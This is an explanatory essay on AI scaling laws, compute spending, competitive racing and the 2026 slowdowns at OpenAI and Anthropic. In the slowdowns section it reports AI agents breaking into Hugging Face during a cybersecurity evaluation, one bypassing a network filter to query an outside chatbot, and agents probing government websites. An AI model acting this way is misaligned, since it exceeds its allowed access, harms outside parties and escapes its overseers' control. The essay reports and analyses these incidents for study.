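# Why Frontier AI Developers Keep Scaling, and How Far Beyond Text Their Models Reach

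## What is being scaled, and what do scaling laws predict?

Scaling means training AI models of much the same design on more data, with more adjustable numbers inside them and therefore more computation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors have raised their spending on it year after year because larger training runs have so far produced more capable models. They started with text and now apply the same methods to images, sound, video, three-dimensional scenes, physical simulations and biological sequences. Much of the case for continuing rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts its data. The formulas have been fairly accurate for that purpose, but people often assume they predict more than they do.

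### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. An English token is about three quarters of a word, according to *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. In other kinds of data, a token may be a patch of an image, a stretch of sound or a letter of DNA. The parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses to predict the next token from the ones before it. Most current models arrange their parameters in a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

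Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. It learns to do so in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. This includes further training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the stage that supplies knowledge and post-training as the stage that gives the model access to it. Once people start using the model, it uses inference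 compute to generate each answer, including any intermediate reasoning it writes before replying.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate in general use. Passing one token forward through a transformer takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error, to find how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens:

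C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running the trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so smaller models need less compute per token.

The rule is approximate but good enough. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in full for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and each count was within 10% of the rule's estimate. For Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

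Mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into blocks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them, so most parameters are unused for any given token. For these models, N in the compute formula has to be the number of active parameters, which is the convention in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has about 670 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would overstate this eighteenfold.

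### Loss, and the formula for it

Developers measure pretraining by log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model given "I really like" assigns a 5% probability to "chocolate", the negative natural logarithm of that probability is about 3.0. The loss is the average of this value over every token in a test text. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain of the right token would score zero.

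The number depends on the test text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. OpenAI's 2026 measurements, for example, are below 1 because the company used its own code as the test text, so they can't be compared with the figures of around 1.9 that follow.

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at Google's laboratory DeepMind, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

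L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "I really like", and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

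The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. For it the formula gives

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, at a hundred times the compute, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

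The first hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.247 to 0.124, a reduction of about 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, a reduction of about 0.06, and bring the total loss to about 1.75. This is what people mean by diminishing returns to scale. The returns diminish gradually because the same multiplication of compute removes about the same share of a remainder that keeps getting smaller.

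We cannot tell from the formula whether a difference of 0.12 in loss is large or small. In terms of prediction, it looks very small. A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the right token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, a model with a loss of 1.81 gives it about 16%, and the ideal predictor would give it 18%. But small differences in loss can accompany larger differences in test scores. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute as Chinchilla, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula puts its loss at 1.99, 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. A reader could not have predicted the size of that gap from the losses alone.

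### From Kaplan to Chinchilla, and a correction

Joel Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that loss falls as a power law, meaning that multiplying the training resources by a given amount always divides the loss by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then established this for transformers, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters, with enough data, cut the loss by about 5%. Their formulas included no minimum loss, though they wrote that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero.

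They also recommended how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. As Hoffmann and colleagues restate it, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers did roughly that, and GPT-3, Gopher and their contemporaries grew to hundreds of billions of parameters while their training data stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

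The DeepMind group found the advice wrong. They estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time found that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They also tested the two recommendations against each other at 10²¹ FLOP, and their model of 2.8 billion parameters beat one of 4.74 billion, the size the earlier law favoured. They attributed the discrepancy mainly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made to the parameters and should shrink as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for every model, so their measurements for short runs came from the middle of longer ones and made small amounts of data look worse than they were. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues used were also very small.

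Part of the gap came from how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded from N the embedding parameters, which make up the table that converts tokens into numbers and are a large share of a small model's parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song calculated that counting the embeddings raised the exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366, a result cited by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

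The Chinchilla constants were also flawed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure, refitted the formula and got different constants. The 2022 constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 and its other two methods also gave about 20. The stated confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

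Two mistakes explained it. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical sizes. The fitting program had also averaged errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best fit, as the DeepMind team confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which bring the optimum back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

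| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 fit (floor 1.69) | Loss, 2024 fit (floor 1.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The ratio of 20 has held up since. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio came out near 20 whichever count they used. The optimal ratio changed with compute only when they distorted the counts systematically, such as by adding a constant to every model's size.

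The irreducible loss, E, is less certain. The 2022 constants put Chinchilla 0.25 above it. The 2024 constants, fitted to a subset of the same data, put Chinchilla only 0.16 above it, which leaves over a third less room for improvement. Newer work has not settled the value. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a law to models of 60 to 271 million parameters and found that almost any low value of E fit their data equally well. They also found that adding the two penalties, as the Chinchilla formula does, left about three times the error of a form in which the larger penalty dominates. In that form, the loss depends mostly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data. Their models are tiny by current standards, so the exact form may not hold for larger ones. Still, any argument from a scaling law that text models have nearly reached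 their limit depends on E, the constant that the fits determine least well.

### How current practice departs from the 2022 recipe

Developers no longer use either law as a recipe, though they still fit formulas of the same family to their own models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

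That cost matters a great deal to a company with many users. With the 2024 constants, the predicted loss is about 2.02 both for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens and for one with 8 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens. The small model takes nearly five times as much compute to train but a quarter as much to run, so by the two-operations rule it uses less compute overall after about 10 trillion tokens of use. (This assumes that the fit still holds at 1,500 tokens per parameter, which is doubtful.) Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* gives this reasoning for overtraining, as the practice is known, and cites Meta's Llama models as an example. Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B but was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The same article describes distillation, in which a developer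 trains a small model to match a large one, for instance on text that the large one has written.

Developers now train many models on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models whose developers report both parameters and tokens. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page on models that anyone can download, put the ratio's growth at 3.1 times a year since 2022. Llama 2 7B was trained on roughly 290 tokens per parameter, about 14 times the recommended ratio, though *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) mistakenly gives the multiple as 290. All these counts come from developers who publish them, which the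 makers of the leading closed models generally do not.

The other large change is the mixture of experts, which *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Macau, describes as the consensus approach. Its scaling law is based on 446 experiments and uses five variables, including the numbers of active parameters and active experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) starts from the Chinchilla form and adds terms for sparsity, the degree to which parameters sit idle. In its experiments, sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget. Arcee AI's Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That is about 1,300 tokens per active parameter but only 43 per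 total parameter, and the 2022 formula does not specify which parameter count to use.

The constants from older scaling laws also do not apply when developers repeat text because good text is running short, or when they mix text with images and sound, which requires separate scaling laws.

### Why a law for loss does not predict abilities

None of these formulas includes a term for an ability. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a new model raises its probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to multiply, but this lowers its overall loss by less than 0.0001.

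Abilities can also appear abruptly while prediction improves smoothly. A model that gets 90% of steps right will complete a 50-step proof about once in 200 attempts, because every step must be right. At 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Scoring only finished proofs would therefore show a sudden jump, while scoring individual steps would show a rise from 90% to 99%. The review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that carefully chosen metrics reduce such irregularities across real tasks without eliminating them. Researchers have also found tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance falls with size before it recovers.

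In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tried to measure how often task performance follows pretraining loss predictably. They re-examined existing data and found a close fit to a linear law (after a suitable transformation) only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. Some of the remaining 61% may still follow a regular curve of another shape, but a developer who has results only from small models does not know in advance which tasks will follow the linear law.

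*Small-Scale Experiments* cites respectable evidence on the other side. In 2025, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss had matching capabilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and tokenization, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. This strongly supports using loss to compare models within one carefully controlled series. But developers change their data from one generation to the next, and rivals never share theirs. In its November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI acknowledges that this difficulty affects its own measurements, since GPT-2's and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability, given what they were trained on.

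In the same post, OpenAI argues for loss as the main measure of progress but acknowledges that it leaves some things out. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and both advances came with lower loss. Yet OpenAI writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The company expects the next reductions to bring further abilities but does not claim to know which ones. It also expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as loss nears its floor, though it does not know where the floor is and offers no derivation for this claim. Some of the largest recent gains do not show up in loss at all. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable without changing its log-perplexity.

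## Why do leading developers keep training larger models?

Developers commit billions of dollars to each generation of models without knowing which abilities it will bring. They do so because more compute has reliably improved their models, customers move to whichever model is best, and a company that stops risks losing its place to a rival. The chips can also run models for customers when they aren't being used for training, and a stronger model may speed up the research behind the next one. Some of these reasons can be checked against the companies' spending. In 2026, two of the leaders also deliberately slowed parts of their training, which is hard to explain by competition alone.

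### Where the compute goes

The final training run of a released model takes a small part of the budget. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute spending for 2024 from figures OpenAI had shown investors, which journalists later reported. Serving users cost $1.8 billion, training $3 billion and research about $2 billion, though the research figure depends on a guess about how OpenAI spreads those costs over several years. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion for training and research together. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI estimated that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives around $390 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

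Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Only MiniMax's share fits the expectation that followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders or train on the output of the leaders' models. Without its video models, that share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

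The best recent figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. According to the filing's figures, set out in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or 26.6%, served revenue-earning use. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reported similar figures, $8.9 billion and 27%, in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*.

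| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The remaining 73% includes free access to Claude and use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff, as well as training. The figures also don't separate final training runs from experiments.

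Anthropic's serving share fell while its revenue grew fourteenfold. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's serving share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to roughly half in 2025. OpenAI has around a billion users and has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Testing the reasons

The technical reason is the best supported. More compute predictably lowers a model's loss, and so far better models have followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Developers spent the savings, and more, on training smarter models because those were worth more to them than cheaper ones. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei described the result as a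 "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities".

A larger final training run is not always the best use of the money. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was market pressure, since a bigger effort would have taken longer. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs after learning to scale post-training productively. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So developers keep buying more compute, but how much of it they put into one model depends on what they have learned from their experiments and how much of a hurry they are in.

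Customers seem to follow quality. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model does a task best. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead by the turn of the year, followed by a drift back to OpenAI as its newer models caught up. Old models also lose their value quickly. The best models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, and Epoch AI infers that a company could not keep its market if its models stopped improving.

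A developer doesn't always need the best model to attract users. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, and Google can put Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome whether or not it is the best model. Low prices also attract use. In one week that month, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Luna brings in less revenue per token, however, so the ranking doesn't show which model earned more. Nor does heavy spending guarantee a return. Meta and xAI have each spent billions of dollars on training, and Second Thoughts judged in May that neither had gained much from it. The commercial motive for training larger models is therefore strongest for a company with a realistic chance of being first or second at something valuable, such as writing software.

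Fear of falling behind is harder to test, because it would lead to much the same spending as the hope of revenue. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and he later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls. Anthropic warns investors of the same risk in its prospectus. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, that model may be the clearest sign of this fear, since a company worried only about the quality of its product would have had less reason to hurry.

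Companies are willing to order so many chips because they can use them for more than one purpose. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and under some of its contracts it owes a minimum payment however little it uses. But it runs that capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so if a training run disappoints, it can use the same chips to answer customers' requests. This makes the order less risky than one for chips that could only train models.

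Anthropic trains new models even though it has too few chips to meet demand, so it isn't just putting idle chips to use. Its prospectus describes customer demand as consistently greater than its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it took in about $6.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving, though the next dollar might have earned less than that average. Yet at least two thirds of its compute went to other work. In effect, Anthropic was giving up sales to build its next models.

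The last reason is the hope that better models will help build their successors. Amodei wrote in January that the current generation might be only one to two years from building the next by itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. This hope can't explain the spending of earlier years, when AI tools were too weak to affect the pace of research much. From now on, though, a lead of a few months is worth far more if the leader can use it to pull further ahead. The prospect of models building their successors also alarms the companies pursuing it.

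### The race as a game

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must choose between racing and slowing to a pace that safety work can match. Each cell below shows how A and then B rank that outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma: both race and end up with 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get by pacing.

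Some events in 2026 fit this account. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which is all that a player in this game can safely offer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), after Anthropic had put off its next training run. It is also plausible that the companies would gain from joint restraint. Világgazdaság points out that slower development could improve Anthropic's profits, since most of its compute earns no direct revenue.

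But Anthropic put off that run without any promise from its rivals, which in the table is the worst thing a developer can do. Its shares still closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The table is also too simple. There are more than two developers, some of them in China, and they choose again every few months, so each can respond to what the others did last time. They can also slow one part of their work and not another. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before it announced the delay.

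The rankings may be wrong. A developer that fears losing control of its models might prefer pacing together to winning alone. With the 3s and 4s in the table swapped, racing is no longer always the better choice. If we treat the numbers as amounts and p as the probability that B paces, A can expect 4p + (1 − p) from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so pacing is better when p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends mostly on whether each side can trust or check the other. We can't tell from public statements which game the developers think they are in, because a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

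Amodei has another answer to the dilemma, which he calls the "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This gives a safety-minded company a reason to stay in front. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing also pushes the others to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place. On the second point he notes that Amodei agrees. (Anthropic also argues that safety research needs frontier models, which is a separate claim.)

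### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI has paused some training after incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

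A second pause came in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models had tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Read literally, OpenAI's wording does not cover ordinary pretraining, in which a model only predicts text and has no tools.

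Anthropic's delay does concern pretraining, and it grew out of a campaign for a slower pace across the industry. Supporters of "pacing" distinguish it from a pause. Daniel Eth, in a comment thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto the car. Amodei took up the term in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and OpenAI soon did too, though thezvi thinks neither company has given them quite the employee-like access it promised.

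In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI, he wants to protect the model better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. Anthropic has also held back some releases while it improves its tools for detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Research and development continue on a smaller scale.

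Anthropic also announced a rule that it is trying out on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a model before it is used to build the next one. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop more capable models first.

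Outsiders can be fairly confident that the postponement is real. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, accepts that the company moved something. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule, since Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work.

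Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, argues that Amodei's proposed law would give officials a kill switch over AI without a plan for keeping them in check. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. This second worry has some force, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can withstand a 90-day wait much more easily than a challenger can. However, a law that binds all rivals would solve the problem in the payoff table by removing the option to race, so a developer that slowed down would not have to hope that the others did too. American law would not bind Chinese developers, but Amodei responds that the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions.

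### A shared limit on perplexity

Any agreement to slow down needs something to measure, and in the November post that published OpenAI's pretraining measurements, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

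Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, whether people or AI systems do the research. OpenAI's models began to produce what he calls groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76 on the company's internal code. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and alignment testing to get harder at the same time. He also thinks that AI systems could lead to many new pretraining methods as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. The post gives no number for the limit.

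A cap on perplexity would catch models that a cap on training compute would miss. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so a model could stay under a compute cap and still be far more capable than the cap was meant to allow. But scores are hard to compare because companies use different test texts and tokens. Microsoft got around this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so Microsoft's score of 0.819 is directly comparable with OpenAI's.

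Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested using bits per byte to compare companies with different tokenizers. This is the loss per token divided by 0.693, which converts it to bits, and then by the average number of bytes in a token. At four bytes per token, a loss of 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without this correction they would make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic had published no figure by early December. thezvi suggests that securities law may be the reason, because the company is in the quiet period after its share sale until 14 December.

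*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, examines a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. It begins with how easily a company could cheat. For example, a company could make a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make its measured perplexity infinite. It would pass any limit and be nearly as useful as before. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones are possible. It may also be unclear whether some changes count as cheating, such as adopting a new tokenizer, training the model to predict several tokens at a time,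 or using data that worsens the score in a way that an auditor's further training could not easily undo.

Their second objection is that researchers would keep inventing better methods while the limit kept companies from using them. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. After two years under a limit, a developer that broke it could train as if it had nine times the compute. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Most ways of slowing AI have a similar problem. For example, a company that moves chips from capability research to safety research can move them back. The limit also does not cover post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the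 limit.

They support the proposal anyway because it would slow development now, when they think safety, security and society are unprepared. A burst of progress later would do net harm only if it outweighed the time gained, and companies might lift the limit gradually, or never. They expect that auditors would notice the worst cheating and that developers could then tighten the rules. They would much prefer a version that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Even the basic version needs a third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki's post does not name one.

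## Is pretraining still improving?

Pretraining is still improving. The best evidence comes from measurements that OpenAI published with its proposal for a shared limit. Its base models got only slightly better between March 2023 and the end of 2025, apart from one unusually large model, and then got much better in 2026. OpenAI plotted the models by date and not by training compute, so we can't tell from the plot how much of the gain came from scale.

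### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. It tested all of them on the same fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is a sensible choice because a model can partly recall text it was trained on instead of predicting it.

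The scores are easier to judge as probabilities. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the probability the model typically assigned to the right token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Chance of ten such tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1 in 20,000 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | 1 in 3,600 |
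| OpenAI model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Range where OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900 |

"Typical" here means the geometric average across tokens, which in real code range from closing brackets that are almost certain to newly invented variable names that are almost impossible to guess. The rise from 37% to 47% compounds over a sequence. Over ten typical tokens, roughly a line of code, the 0.76 model is ten times as likely as GPT-3.5 to produce exactly what OpenAI's programmers wrote.

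OpenAI associates these scores with abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well, while models scoring below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. thezvi accepts the account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since nearly everything else about the models was improving over the same years. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. This is true by definition, because the score measures how well a model predicts what someone wrote, including any mistakes. A model that predicted a programmer's bug would score better than one that predicted the correct line.

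### The change of pace in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the scores. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as steeply. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

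Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

The old pace describes this progress poorly, though, because OpenAI made nearly all of it in one step at the start. GPT-4 scored 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, which is about as much as METR's first line falls from 2022 to February 2026. thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, followed by what thezvi calls a huge leap in the models up to GPT-6.2.

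The steep line is also uncertain, since it covers less than a year. The fit has four adjustable numbers (two slopes, a starting level and a date for the break) and only about a dozen points. A longer average may be a better guide if 2026 turns out to have been exceptional. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model, which existed by November 2026, the score fell by 0.15, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, the next drop of 0.06 would take about a year and a half.

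### What GPT-4.5 showed

OpenAI released few models from larger pretraining runs during the flat years, so those years are weak evidence that larger runs had stopped working. It put much of its effort into post-training, and Epoch AI estimated that it trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. A developer can also build several releases on one base model, and these would all get the same score.

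GPT-4.5 was the exception. OpenAI released it in early 2025 after a run that probably cost several hundred million dollars, and it scored close to GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. The large run gave OpenAI a base model about a year ahead of the rest of its series, as we would expect from a scaling law.

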